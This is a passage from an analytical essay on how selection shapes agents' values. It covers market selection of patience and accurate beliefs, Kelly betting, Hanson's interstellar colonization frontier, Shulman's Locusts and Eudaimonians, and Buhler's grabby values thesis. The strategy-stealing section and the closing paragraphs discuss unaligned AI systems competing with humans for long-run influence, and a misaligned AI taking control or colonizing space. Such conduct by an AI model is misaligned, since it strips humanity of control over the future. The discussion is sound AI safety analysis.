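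The theorems also generally assume that behaviour adjusts much faster than preferences, so that each time the mix of preferences changes, everyone reaches the new equilibrium before selection acts again. In the market with two producers, the overconfident producer gains only after its rival has cut output. Until then, it earns 0.28 less than it would without the bias. If rivals are slow to notice, or the market changes before they react, overconfidence may disappear before it becomes profitable.

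Agents can also fake their preferences. If others treat an agent better because it seems proud or generous, it would do even better by seeming that way while acting selfishly. Robson and Samuelson, whom Ao and Wu cite, argued in 2011 that agents imitate successful signals until the signals stop working, which may lead to an endless cycle of new signals and imitators. Frank's answer was that being able to fake some signals has a drawback. People blush and tense up automatically, and someone who could consciously control these reactions might respond more slowly to danger.

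Heifetz and colleagues extended their model to let agents display a false bias, at a cost equal to a constant, c, times the square of the difference between the displayed bias and the true one. In the market example, producers eventually display an overestimate of about 1 whatever the value of c. Their true overestimate is 0.8 if c is 1, 0.5 if c is 0.25, and close to zero if c is close to zero. When c is small, a population may therefore look much more overconfident than it is.

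Finally, someone may choose an agent's goals deliberately rather than leave them to selection. Fershtman and Judd showed in 1987 that a firm's owner can profit by paying a manager to pursue something other than profit, provided rivals know about the contract. Suppose two firms have costs of 5 per unit, and the price is 20 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 25. If one owner bases the manager's pay 40% on profit and 60% on sales revenue, that firm produces more and makes 28, while its rival produces less and makes 16. If both owners do this, each firm makes 18.

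This is the same trap as in the market with overconfident producers, but owners can fall into it in a single round of contracts. Designers also don't have to choose the most profitable goals. An owner who cares about something other than money can keep a manager with unprofitable goals for as long as the firm can bear the losses.

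## Patience, risk and the slow accumulation of wealth

A firm whose owner keeps accepting losses will lose market share, even if nobody attacks it and firms never copy themselves. The same can happen to agents that live forever and only save, invest and spend. Those whose wealth grows fastest come to own a larger share of the world's wealth, so their goals have more influence on what happens.

Economists first used this idea to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. Critics had objected that managers lacked the information to maximize them. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that firms that happened to act like profit maximizers would gain resources and the rest would lose them. Cootner similarly argued in 1964 that people who forecast stock prices well would grow rich, and their trades would bring prices closer to their true values. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection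 and Asset Pricing*, call the idea that markets shift wealth towards rational decision-makers the market selection hypothesis. They point out that economists relied on it for decades before anyone examined it formally.

### Patience

Suppose two investors differ only in their discount rates, which are 1% and 2% a year. Both have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of their spending is worth the same to them. Such investors spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year, equal to their discount rate, whatever return they expect. The two hold the same investments, but the patient investor spends 1% of its wealth a year and the other spends 2%, so the patient investor's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster. After t years, the ratio of its wealth to the other's has increased by a factor of e^(0.01t).

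The ratio of the patient investor's wealth to the impatient investor's doubles in about 70 years and increases about 1,100-fold in 700. If they started equal, the impatient investor then owns less than 0.1% of their combined wealth. It can still grow richer in absolute terms: with a return of 5%, its wealth would grow by 3% a year. The patient investor spends less on what it values than the impatient one does for the first 69 years, but about 550 times as much after 700 years.

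The calculation doesn't depend on what the investors buy. An impatient paperclip maximizer, which turns its steel into clips as soon as it can, falls behind at the same rate as an equally impatient art collector.

### Accurate beliefs

Investors can also gain from each other's mistakes. Suppose someone tosses a coin once a year, and it lands heads 60% of the time. Traders can buy contracts that pay one unit for heads and contracts that pay one unit for tails. Blume and Easley show that a trader with logarithmic utility divides its savings between the two kinds in proportion to how likely it thinks each outcome is.

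Let one trader correctly believe that the chance of heads is 60%, while another believes it is 55%. When the coin lands heads, the accurate trader's wealth rises by a factor of 60/55 relative to the mistaken trader's. When it lands tails, the ratio changes by a factor of 40/45. The logarithm of the ratio therefore rises each year by an average of

0.6 × ln(60/55) + 0.4 × ln(40/45) ≈ 0.005

so the accurate trader gains on the other by about 0.5% a year. This quantity is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the mistaken trader's beliefs. It measures the error in those beliefs and is zero only if they are exactly right.

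The price of each contract reflects the traders' average belief, weighted by their wealth, so it approaches the truth as the accurate trader grows richer. The traders' shares of wealth change exactly as a statistician's probabilities would if she treated each trader's belief as a hypothesis and updated after every toss.

Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index, which for these traders is

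−(discount rate) − (error in beliefs)

In the long run, the trader with the highest index owns almost everything. If the accurate trader discounts the future at 2% and the mistaken one at 1%, their indices are −0.020 and −0.015, so the mistaken trader ends up with almost all the wealth. The market price of heads then stays at 55% forever.

Economists' early models gave accurate traders a smaller advantage than later ones did. In 1992 Blume and Easley studied traders who all save in the same way, and found that those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. Sandroni (2000) explains in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if no trader does this, the winners need not be those who predict most accurately. Sandroni then let traders choose how much to save, and found that if they are equally patient and some predict correctly, only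 those who predict correctly survive.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this result to any economy where total resources stay within fixed limits and markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on everything they disagree about. In such an economy, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives, because a cautious trader whose investments grow slowly can keep up by saving more.

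The proof compares how much two traders value one more unit of consumption, written u′₁ and u′₂. Once they have made every trade that benefits both,

u′₂ / u′₁ = k × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ × P₁/P₂

Here k is a constant, β is the weight a trader puts on next year relative to this year, and P is the probability the trader had assigned to the events that happened. If trader 1 has the higher survival index, the right-hand side grows without limit. Trader 1 cannot consume more than exists, so u′₁ cannot fall to zero. Therefore u′₂ must grow without limit, which happens only if trader 2's consumption shrinks to nothing. The shapes of the utility functions don't affect the right-hand side.

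A trader with accurate beliefs may end up poorer than one with mistaken beliefs if it cannot bet against the mistake. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, the only asset two traders can buy doubles their money each period. One trader knows this, while the other believes the asset triples their money. The optimist saves more because it expects a higher return, and no contract lets the accurate trader profit from that mistake. After nine periods, the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 2.5%.

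Traders with accurate beliefs can also fail to win in complete markets. Ordinary utility functions use one number for both an agent's dislike of risk and its reluctance to postpone spending. Borovička (2011), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, separated the two and found that mistaken traders could then survive alongside accurate ones or take over. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains that an optimist earns more by holding risky assets but suffers from more volatile returns, and that its beliefs also change how much it saves. With ordinary utility functions, the combined effect always favours the more accurate trader.

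### Growth and the speed of selection

The shape of the utility function matters again if total wealth grows without limit. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) combines an investor's patience, the accuracy of its beliefs and its relative risk aversion, γ, into a survival index for a growing economy. γ measures how quickly an extra unit loses value as the agent gets richer. It is 0 for an agent that values all units equally and 1 for an agent with logarithmic utility.

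In Yan's version the investor with the lowest index survives. Blume and Easley derive a similar index in which the highest wins. If we reverse its sign to match Yan's and leave out a term that is the same for everyone, it is

discount rate + γ × growth rate + error in beliefs

Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year. An investor with a discount rate of 1% and a γ of 2 has an index of 0.05. A less patient investor, with a discount rate of 2% and a γ of 1, has an index of 0.04 and wins. It would still win if it thought the coin had a 55% chance of landing heads, which would raise its index to 0.045. If the economy did not grow, the less patient investor would lose.

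Even without any risk, an agent with high risk aversion (a high γ) can fall behind in wealth. If it expects to be richer later, it has little reason to save, so it spends more now.

Yan found that slight differences in preferences can let investors with false beliefs dominate a market, and that selection against false beliefs is extremely slow in any case. In the coin example, if the two traders start with equal wealth and are equally patient, the accurate one typically needs almost 140 years to become twice as rich as the other. After 100 years, the mistaken trader still has a 30% chance of being ahead through luck.

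In a growing economy, selection seems to favour agents with a lower γ, because a lower γ means a lower index. The derivation assumes that γ is above zero, which ensures that no trader ever risks its last unit. It therefore doesn't cover agents that value all units equally, which have a γ of zero and sometimes risk their last unit.

### How much to bet

Suppose that an agent can repeatedly stake any part of its wealth on an even-money bet that it wins 60% of the time. If it stakes a fraction f each time, the logarithm of its wealth grows by an average of

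0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is highest when f is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In the table, typical growth is what the agent gets if it wins exactly 60% of its bets.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth in expected wealth per bet | Typical growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin |

The Kelly rule, named after a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly, is to stake the fraction of one's wealth that maximizes long-run growth. A trader with logarithmic utility and accurate beliefs follows it automatically. At even odds, putting 60% of one's wealth on heads and 40% on tails has the same result as staking 20% on heads and keeping the rest.

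After 50 bets, an agent that stakes everything each time has on average 9,100 times its original wealth, while one that follows the Kelly rule has seven times. The larger average comes entirely from a chance of about eight in a trillion of winning all 50 bets, which would multiply the agent's wealth by more than a quadrillion. If it loses any bet, it has nothing. The Kelly bettor typically ends with 2.7 times what it started with.

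A paperclip maximizer that values every clip equally would rather stake everything, and by its own values this isn't a mistake. But if many such agents each bet their own fortunes, nearly all of them would soon be ruined, and more cautious agents would own most of what was left. An observer who saw only the survivors might conclude that caution was the better strategy, even though the reckless agents would have made more clips on average.

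Even an agent that values all units equally has a reason for caution if resources are limited and it can wait. Suppose that nobody can own more than 1,000 times what the agent starts with. If it stakes everything on each bet, it reaches this limit only by winning ten in a row, which has a probability of about 0.6%. If it stakes 20% of its wealth each time, it will almost surely reach the limit eventually, typically after about 340 bets.

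### Shared and independent risks

Staking everything can be a good strategy for an agent with many copies that bet on separate coins. Suppose 1,000 copies each stake their only unit. About 600 win, which brings their total wealth to about 1,200. If each winner gives half its wealth to a new copy after every round, and all the copies keep staking everything, total wealth grows by about 20% per bet, ten times the typical growth of a Kelly bettor. A family that starts with one copy has a two-thirds chance of dying out, but the chance is only about 1.7% for a family that starts with ten and negligible for one that starts with 1,000.

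If a single coin toss decides every copy's bet, 1,000 copies of an agent are no safer than one. Selection therefore favours agents that are bold about risks that affect each copy separately, but cautious about risks that affect all copies at once, such as a financial crash or a war. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Robin Hanson similarly expected sexual reproduction to favour only slight risk aversion, except in small populations.

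The winners also have to spread their winnings. If each of the 1,000 copies keeps what it wins and stakes it all on its own next toss, there is less than a 4% chance that any of them has anything left after 20 bets.

Blume and Easley make a similar criticism of an argument about financial markets. De Long and colleagues suggested in 1991 that traders who underestimate risk could survive as a group, because a lucky few would grow rich enough to make up for the rest. But if the number of traders is fixed and they don't share their winnings, the market share of each trader who underestimates risk eventually falls to almost nothing, and so does the group's. The lucky few can make up for the rest indefinitely only if there are infinitely many traders.

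### Will selection produce agents that care about the distant future?

Hanson, an economist, used Blume and Easley's 1992 results to predict what our descendants will want. He argued that evolution has made humans impatient because we reproduce sexually. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* explains that a child has only half of a parent's genes, so evolution favours parents who value a benefit to their child a generation from now half as much as a benefit to themselves today. If a generation lasts 25 years, this is a discount rate of about 2.8% a year, which Hanson considers roughly consistent with actual rates of return. He expected this reason for impatience to disappear, and very patient agents to win, as people found ways to pass on information without sexual reproduction.

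*Long Views Are Coming* extends the argument to firms, nations, religions and other groups that compete to shape the future. So far, competition has mainly rewarded short-term behaviour because long-term planning is difficult. Foragers planned little further than a hunt, farmers learned to save grain for the winter, and modern organisations can make modest plans for a few years ahead. Hanson expects competition to increasingly favour those who can plan further ahead, until agents that care about the distant future dominate. He would welcome this because such agents would not neglect risks to humanity's survival. He is more hesitant about creating powerful organisations whose preferences conflict with those of living people.

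Investments have long earned more than the rate of economic growth, so a patient organisation could have bought a great deal of future influence cheaply. Hanson considers three explanations for why patient organisations do not already dominate: genes still control how much we discount the future, people are too bad at long-term planning to be trusted with it, or cultures are still learning how to do it. He leans towards the third, because he thinks cultures have not yet found a reliable way to stop managers from wasting or stealing the assets they hold. Cultures have done better with long-term investments that are harder to steal, such as converting people to a religion.

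Theft and confiscation could cancel the advantage of patience. Suppose the investor who spends 1% a year also has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, while its rival is safe. The patient investor's chance of keeping its fortune for 700 years is about one in 1,100, which offsets its 1,100-fold gain. A tax of 1% a year that applied only to large fortunes would also remove its advantage once it was rich enough to pay. A tax that took the same percentage from both investors would not change the advantage.

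*Two Arguments Against Patient Philanthropy* reports the philosopher David Thorstad's claim that most Western democracies prohibit charities from investing indefinitely to give more later. Such laws are a response to the accumulation the model predicts. Voters who don't want a patient foundation to own most of the country can stop it long before 700 years have passed.

A fortune may also outlast the values of the person who made it. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* lists reasons for even a perfectly patient donor to discount future money, including the possibility that those who later control it will spend it in ways the donor would not approve of. If each generation of heirs has a 10% chance of abandoning the founder's goals, those goals have about a 5% chance of surviving for 28 generations, or 700 years. This is a bigger problem for the founder's plan than for Hanson's prediction,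 because patience still spreads if the heirs who want something else are just as patient.

Agents that take a long view may also have less freedom to pursue their other goals. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson observes that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year but may not survive for decades. In the model with two investors, anything they spend on what they value is such a cost. An investor that spent only 0.1% of its wealth a year would eventually overtake the one that spends 1%, and one that spent even less would eventually overtake both.

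## Whether values that favour expansion win the competition for space

An investor who spends slightly less than everyone else eventually owns more than they do. Competition among colonists spreading between the stars may work similarly, because a colony that uses resources for other things it values has fewer left for reaching the next star. If this effect is strong, the agents that end up with most of the universe may want little except to expand.

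### Hanson's model of the frontier

Astronomers who wrote about alien civilizations often relied on their intuitions about society. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for instance, argued that aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves, leaving only peaceful ones to colonize the galaxy. Hanson (1998) tried to replace such guesses with an economic model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*.

In the model, a seed is a spacecraft that can found a colony at an oasis, which is a place with usable resources, such as a star. The colony grows and then launches seeds of its own, most of which perish on the way. Technology has stopped improving, and colonists differ in what they want. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive takes it.

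Write R for the resources a colony has when it launches its seeds, C for the cost of each seed, and A for the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. At the leading edge, where every oasis ahead is empty, each colony founds an average of

G = R / (C × A)

new ones. Hanson showed that G must equal 1 there, so each colony only just replaces itself, however fast it grows.

Suppose a colony starts with enough resources to build one seed and doubles them every ten years. The next oasis is 100 light-years away, the flight takes 160 years, and one seed in 16 survives it. A colony that waits 40 years can launch 16 seeds, one of which arrives. Each generation then takes 200 years, so the frontier advances at half the speed of light. A colony that waits 50 years can launch 32 seeds and expects two to arrive, but its descendants take 210 years per step and fall behind. A colony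 that waits only 30 years can launch just eight, and lines that do this die out. The colonists who stay at the frontier are therefore those who put all their growth into seeds and launch as soon as they can expect one to arrive.

This is extremely wasteful, since 15 of every 16 seeds in the example perish. Colonists would also devote far more resources to tougher seeds. If a new design halved the risk over each stretch of the journey, one seed in four would survive instead of one in 16, so a colony would spend up to four times as many resources on each seed. This multiple grows with the danger. Hanson calculated that when a colony has to launch a trillion ordinary seeds for one to survive, a million of the tougher ones are worth as much.

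Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks and an occasional sapling. Colonists who fall behind hurry after the frontier and have no interest in building lasting civilizations. He suggested that such a wave could have passed our solar system long ago, leaving the large, quiet region of unused resources that astronomers observe. If so, astronomers should eventually find evidence such as wreckage, abandoned mines, a shortage of the resources that allow fast growth, and a distant wall of colonization.

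Suppose that some of the colonists in the example spend 10% of their resources on making life pleasant before they launch any seeds. They need about 1.5 more years to gather enough resources for 16 seeds, which reduces their speed by about 0.75%. After a million years the frontier is 500,000 light-years from its origin. These colonists are about 3,800 light-years behind it, and others have already taken the best oases in front of them.

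### Whether anyone could restrain the frontier

Enforceable property rights would remove much of this pressure. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that colonists in the same area could enforce them against each other. Hanson replied that if property rights had any effect, they would slow the wave down, so anyone who ignored them would get ahead, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In a later message, Wei Dai wondered whether regions would need to race only at their borders and could leave their interiors largely untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long.

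*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) considers when restraint might work. A stable central government could keep colonization slow if it ensured for a million years that all colonists had nearly the same personality. While the region around Earth was still growing and innovating quickly, that region could send richer and more advanced expeditions after anyone who broke away. After its growth slowed, fast colonists could get so far ahead that no threat or reward from behind would influence them. The decisive period therefore begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible.

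Hanson presented this as one scenario among several. He estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

### The Locusts and the Eudaimonians

The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Hanson's argument in 2012, and Jim Buhler takes up the reply in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023). Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to colonize an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start creating happy lives.

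According to this imitation argument, a patient agent with any values can copy the most competitive strategy first and pursue its values later. The Eudaimonians avoid the 0.75% loss of speed in the example above because they devote no resources to happiness during the race. Their probes only need to carry instructions to pursue happiness afterwards.

Shulman estimated how much those instructions would slow a probe. A probe needs an enormous store of data to navigate, build factories and run its own AI system, and the instructions for later might add a billionth to it. If the data store makes up a thousandth of the probe, the instructions add a trillionth to the whole. Assuming that this slows the probe by a trillionth, the Eudaimonians fall 0.01 light-years behind while the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years. Random differences in the distances between stars, or a few unlucky collisions,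 would affect the probes' progress far more.

### A finite universe and faithful copies

If the Eudaimonians were slower by only a trillionth, the difference would not have time to matter, because space is expanding. Distant galaxies are receding from us, and only those within some billions of light-years are reachable. The same handicap would matter if reachable space were unlimited. Suppose that the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart. The Eudaimonians would be 10 light-years behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 trillion light-years, and a trillion light-years behind after the Locusts had travelled a trillion trillion. The Locusts would have surrounded them long before then.

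The limit helps the Eudaimonians much less if their handicap is larger. At 0.75%, they would be 7.5 million light-years behind after the Locusts had travelled a billion light-years. Shulman's conclusion therefore depends on the Eudaimonians postponing nearly everything they care about, not only on the universe being finite.

They must also still want happy lives when the race is over. Shulman pointed out that computers can store several copies of their instructions, compare them and correct errors, so they need not mutate as animals do. If each of three copies of a bit has a one in a million chance of flipping, a majority vote is wrong only if at least two flip, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion.

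The more generations of probes there are, the more reliable the copying has to be. Crossing 10 billion light-years in steps of 100 light-years takes 100 million generations. For a line of probes to have a 99% chance of keeping its original goal, the chance of losing it in each generation must be below one in 10 billion. If the probes covered the same distance in ten generations, a one-in-a-thousand chance of loss per generation would be low enough.

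Ten generations may be more realistic. *Eternity in six hours* examines colonization by probes that travel directly between galaxies, with each site launching far more of them than earlier studies assumed. A single solar system might have enough energy and material to send one to every reachable galaxy. *Space races* notes that Hanson's short steps give selection many generations to work, whereas long-range colonization has few generations and uses limited resources. The earlier long-range model was not optimized for speed, however, so competition might still push colonists towards other methods.

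Error correction protects the stored text of a goal, but an AI system that learns during its journey, or designs its own successor, may come to interpret that text differently. Such accidents would not spread quickly, because a line of probes that lost the goal of happy lives would gain only a trillionth in speed. The Eudaimonians would therefore lose territory only about as fast as the accidents happened.

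### Patience and the cost of keeping up

Hanson accepted much of Shulman's argument in a comment under the post. He agreed that a group with a large part of the initial frontier could end up with a large part of the unburned resources. To do so, it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for its own purposes only after the oasis had fallen too far behind the frontier to make a difference. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

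The people who pay for the probes would still need some patience, since they would never see most of the results. Another commenter asked why anyone would build probes to create happiness far away when simple replicators would be easier. Shulman replied that launching the first probes would take a huge collective effort, and few people would support a plan that only made more probes. They might support one that promised to send back knowledge and resources or to create something they valued.

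The Eudaimonians also have a reason to stop racing before the Locusts do. Suppose that burning one star to launch more probes would win an average of half a star further out. The Locusts would burn it because they have no other use for it. The Eudaimonians would keep it because burning it would mean a net loss of half a star's worth of happy lives. The Locusts gain much territory this way only if using far more resources keeps making their expansion faster. Shulman's examples suggest that the last efforts, such as taking apart whole solar systems for a one in ten trillion chance of reaching the frontier, would achieve very little. There is also less territory left to win as the universe fills up.

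Keeping up with the Locusts uses up a lot of resources even if it works. If the two civilizations split the universe equally and each burns half of what it holds, the Eudaimonians can turn only a quarter of the total into happy lives. Shulman argues that the Locusts would not take nearly everything, which could be true even if a great deal were wasted.

### Who owns the space behind the frontier

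The Eudaimonians would gain little by waiting if the Locusts could conquer them as soon as they turned to creating happy lives. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson assumes that the Locusts could not, because sending seeds takes so many resources, and even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself so well, that an invasion would use more resources than it gained. Weapons that destroy an oasis from far away might require few resources, but the attacker would not acquire those of the oasis.

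This assumption matters because owners who had to use all their resources for defence would have none left to enjoy. Shulman thought interstellar distances would help defenders. He conceded that the need for defence might rule out very slow projects, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years, but the owners could use up their resources quickly instead.

In his comment, Hanson referred Shulman to the part of the chapter about colonists who stay behind. A colony that launches its seeds can leave a few colonists behind with a tiny fraction of its resources. In the example with 16 seeds, leaving 0.1% of the resources behind delays each generation by about five days. After a million years, a lineage that does this is 36 light-years behind the frontier, which is less than a single step, so selection against leaving colonists behind is weak.

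The few who stay could still transform the region by developing their oasis, sending seeds to the deserted ones nearby, and defending what they have taken. Hanson concluded that for a long time after the wave has passed, most activity in a region would depend on the goals the frontier colonists happened to leave behind. He called these goals somewhat arbitrary, since selection at the frontier does little to determine them.

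The fastest colonists therefore do not necessarily determine how most of the universe is used. A wave of colonists who cared only about speed could leave behind a galaxy of poets or paperclip factories if a few of them had a slight tendency to settle down and produce those things. Hanson agreed in 1998 that mutations could plausibly produce squatters who stayed behind the pioneers, but he had not modelled this and did not know how often it would happen. His original paper left out slower waves of colonists with other preferences. He calculated that a second wave from the same origin would reach less than half the volume of the first if it moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed.

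### Strategy stealing

The imitation argument does not depend on space travel. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applies it to competition between people and unaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with ours. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gives them a similar amount of flexible influence, which is power they can later use for whatever they want.

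The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

Christiano begins with a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. He cites an argument by Jessica Taylor for hoping that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go to things that humans like. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, then by symmetry each of the 100 competitors should expect to end up with 1%. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* gives what it calls a caricature of the underlying picture, in which agents first maximize their influence and then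 use it to fulfil their values.

The Eudaimonians are a special case of this, with galaxies as the flexible resource. But Taylor's argument concerns games in which the players divide a fixed total. If they can also destroy part of the total, or threaten to, players with equal power may get unequal results. An agent that would suffer more from a war may concede more to avoid it, even if it can copy every move its rival makes.

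Christiano does not claim that the assumption always holds. People can copy an unaligned AI's strategy only if they can build AI systems that pursue influence for them as effectively as the unaligned AI pursues it for itself. Even people who know how may not bother. Christiano worried in particular that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

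People may also care less about the distant future than an AI does. Suppose humans start with 99% of all resources but set aside only a tenth of them for long-run influence, while the AI sets aside all of its own. The AI then has about 9% of the resources that will shape the future instead of 1%. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage that leaves the rest of the argument intact. He is right if people invest what they set aside as patiently as the AI does. If they keep withdrawing a little each year, they continue to lose ground, like the investor who spends 2% a year instead of 1%.

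Wei Dai thought Christiano was too relaxed about this. If people would decide on reflection that the long term deserved much more weight, a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the value they might have had. Even if the assumption is true, people may gain influence too late to get what they want.

Wei Dai's main objection was that people make mistakes and cannot understand every strategy a clever AI might use. A system that respects its user's current wishes will act on the user's mistakes, while a system that overrides those wishes is harder to control. Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to choose the strategy. The user can ask the system to acquire flexible influence and keep the user in control of it, and let the system judge which resources will be useful. The difficulty is then to build a system that people can trust with such a broad request. If they can, they don't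 have to understand their rival's plan to copy it.

### Selection within and between civilizations

Hardly anyone disputes that some values encourage expansion more than others. An agent that wants to spread for its own sake, for example, will probably take more stars than one that considers colonies a kind of pollution. Buhler builds on this with the thesis that, all else being equal, values that encourage expansion will be more common among the civilizations and AI systems that have taken the most territory. He calls the thesis trivially true and is unsure how much it matters.

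Civilizations that want more strongly to expand could gain little extra space by travelling faster. In the same amount of time, a civilization that spreads at 99% of the speed of light reaches about 97% of the volume it would reach at 99.9%. A commenter on Buhler's post suggested that with efficient enough propulsion, even civilizations with only a slight desire to expand would travel at nearly the speed of light, so fanatics would gain almost nothing from their stronger desire. If the best engines were much slower and each increase in speed took far more resources, fanatics could gain a great deal.

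Buhler distinguishes selection between civilizations, in which those with more expansionist values get more territory, from selection within a civilization, in which the most expansionist members come to control more of its resources. He thinks selection within civilizations has far more scope, unless an early value lock-in stops it by fixing which values are in control.

The effect of a delay supports his view. Suppose that two civilizations start a billion light-years apart and expand at half the speed of light, but one of them first spends 1,000 years deciding what it values. Their border shifts by 250 light-years, which hardly matters at that scale. If two groups in the same solar system make the same choices, the other group has already spread 500 light-years in every direction by the time the thoughtful group launches its seeds. The delay can then make the thoughtful group lose the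 competition for space.

Buhler gives two reasons to expect strong selection within a civilization. The first is that advanced AI could make selection much faster. The second is that people today are rich enough to survive while valuing almost anything, which Hanson calls a "dream time", but agents in an all-out race for space would not be.

One commenter guessed that selection between civilizations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. The commenter thought the people trying to control the development of advanced AI seemed more expansionist than average, but not drastically so. Strong selection would require many different agents to compete for a long time, with the successful ones gaining influence. Buhler replied that the relevant race has not started. If advanced AI leaves its creators' values free to compete, he expects those who want to expand at any cost to outpace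 those who want to expand safely. People who joined the faster group to make it more careful would gradually lose their places in it because they would slow it down.

His answer describes how strong selection could happen but does not show that it will. He assumes that the faster group gains a significant advantage from carelessness and that nobody stops the race. Will Aldred raised a different difficulty. Natural selection and culture may shape a species' values, but if the species then loses control to an AI system with accidental goals, those goals could be almost anything, and much of the earlier selection would no longer matter.

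Values may also matter because of what an agent refuses to do. Another commenter asked how many routes lead to the most advanced technology. If there are many, an agent that objects to one can take another. But if the only route involves something it won't accept, such as running programs that suffer, agents without that objection will overtake it.

### Concern about suffering as a handicap

Buhler accepts that the Eudaimonians might do almost as well as the Locusts, because both want more of something. But he argues that agents who also want to prevent something are at a much greater disadvantage. He compares "positive utilitarians", who value pleasure and count nothing as bad, with people who value pleasure but also want to avoid suffering.

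Suppose the second group would cause x units of suffering for every 10 units of value if it expanded without precautions. Buhler calls x/10 the group's disvalue penalty. The positive utilitarians have a penalty of zero, so they have no reason to slow down. The second group has a reason to spend time and resources on avoiding suffering, and to ask whether it should colonize space at all.

If the penalty x is 4, the group still gains 6 units on balance for every 10 it creates, so it wants every star it can get. If x is 12, it loses 2 units for every 10, and careless expansion is worse than not expanding. A moderate penalty therefore gives the group a reason to be cautious without removing its motive to race. Caution is a disadvantage only if it slows the group down.

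The obvious reply is that the group could race first and take precautions later, as the Eudaimonians do with happiness. Buhler gives several reasons why it often could not:

- The group would have to be patient enough.
- Some suffering would happen during the race, for instance in simulations or programs that are useful for colonization. The group would also have to think about how to avoid destructive conflicts before it met its rivals.
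- If its values drifted or somebody tampered with them, the result could be terrible by its own standards, so it would want to guard against this early.
- People who worry about suffering now also tend to doubt that colonizing space is a good idea, and the two attitudes may be hard to separate.
- The group may mind suffering that it causes more than suffering that it fails to prevent.

He adds that the argument doesn't need all of these to be true. He also thinks suffering is a special case among the things an agent might want to avoid. An agent that likes buildings and hates trees might create trees by mistake, or meet a rival who threatens to plant them, but it would rarely find trees useful for building. Pain-like signals, by contrast, may be useful for training minds, and a small error in a plan to create pleasure could create suffering instead.

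Precautions handicap a group much less if it takes them once than if it has to repeat them at every oasis. If it can work out before launch how to design probes that don't suffer, it loses time only once, and the delay matters mainly against rivals close to home. If prevention instead takes 10% of each colony's resources, the group loses 0.75% of its speed for as long as the race lasts. Shulman suggested in his replies to commenters that probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with relatively little computing. That would limit how much suffering the race itself could cause compared with what happened later.

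Buhler's last reason may be the most important. If a careful group gives up a star and a careless rival takes it, the suffering happens anyway. A group that counts all suffering equally, whoever causes it, therefore has a strong reason to take the star first, even if suffering is all it cares about. It would hold back only if it minded causing suffering much more than allowing it, or if its own arrival made a disastrous conflict more likely. So the handicap depends on these attitudes and risks as well as on how much the group hates suffering.

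Commenters raised other doubts. One observed that religious people devote much effort to things other than growth and still seem to have more children than average. Another cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that knowledge keeps growing only in societies that tolerate criticism and correct their mistakes. Such societies might also make moral progress, so the best colonizers might care about suffering. But criticism that improves technology doesn't necessarily make people kinder, since a society could allow open debate about engineering while suppressing debate about whose pain counts.

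If Buhler is right, the effect on the total amount of suffering is unclear. Agents who don't care about suffering have no reason to prevent it, but nobody can extort anything from them by threatening to cause it. One commenter suggested that a universe they controlled might therefore contain fewer catastrophes caused by threats. Buhler agreed that this was possible if the winners were indifferent to suffering, but pointed out that their indifference would not prevent suffering they caused by accident or as a by-product.

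### If all civilizations end up alike

Strong selection would make it less important which civilization colonizes our part of the universe. *The convergent path to the stars*, a 2025 review by Maxime Riché, argues that selection should narrow the range of values and abilities we expect in the agents with the most influence over what a space-faring civilization becomes. This selection would come from a series of races in which the winner takes almost everything, as well as from evolutionary pressures and other filters.

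If different civilizations ended up with similar values, human extinction would be a smaller loss, because another civilization would eventually use the same galaxies for similar purposes. Riché argues that this would make it less valuable to prevent extinction, but no less valuable to prevent AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals. A misaligned AI could colonize space itself and keep those other civilizations out.

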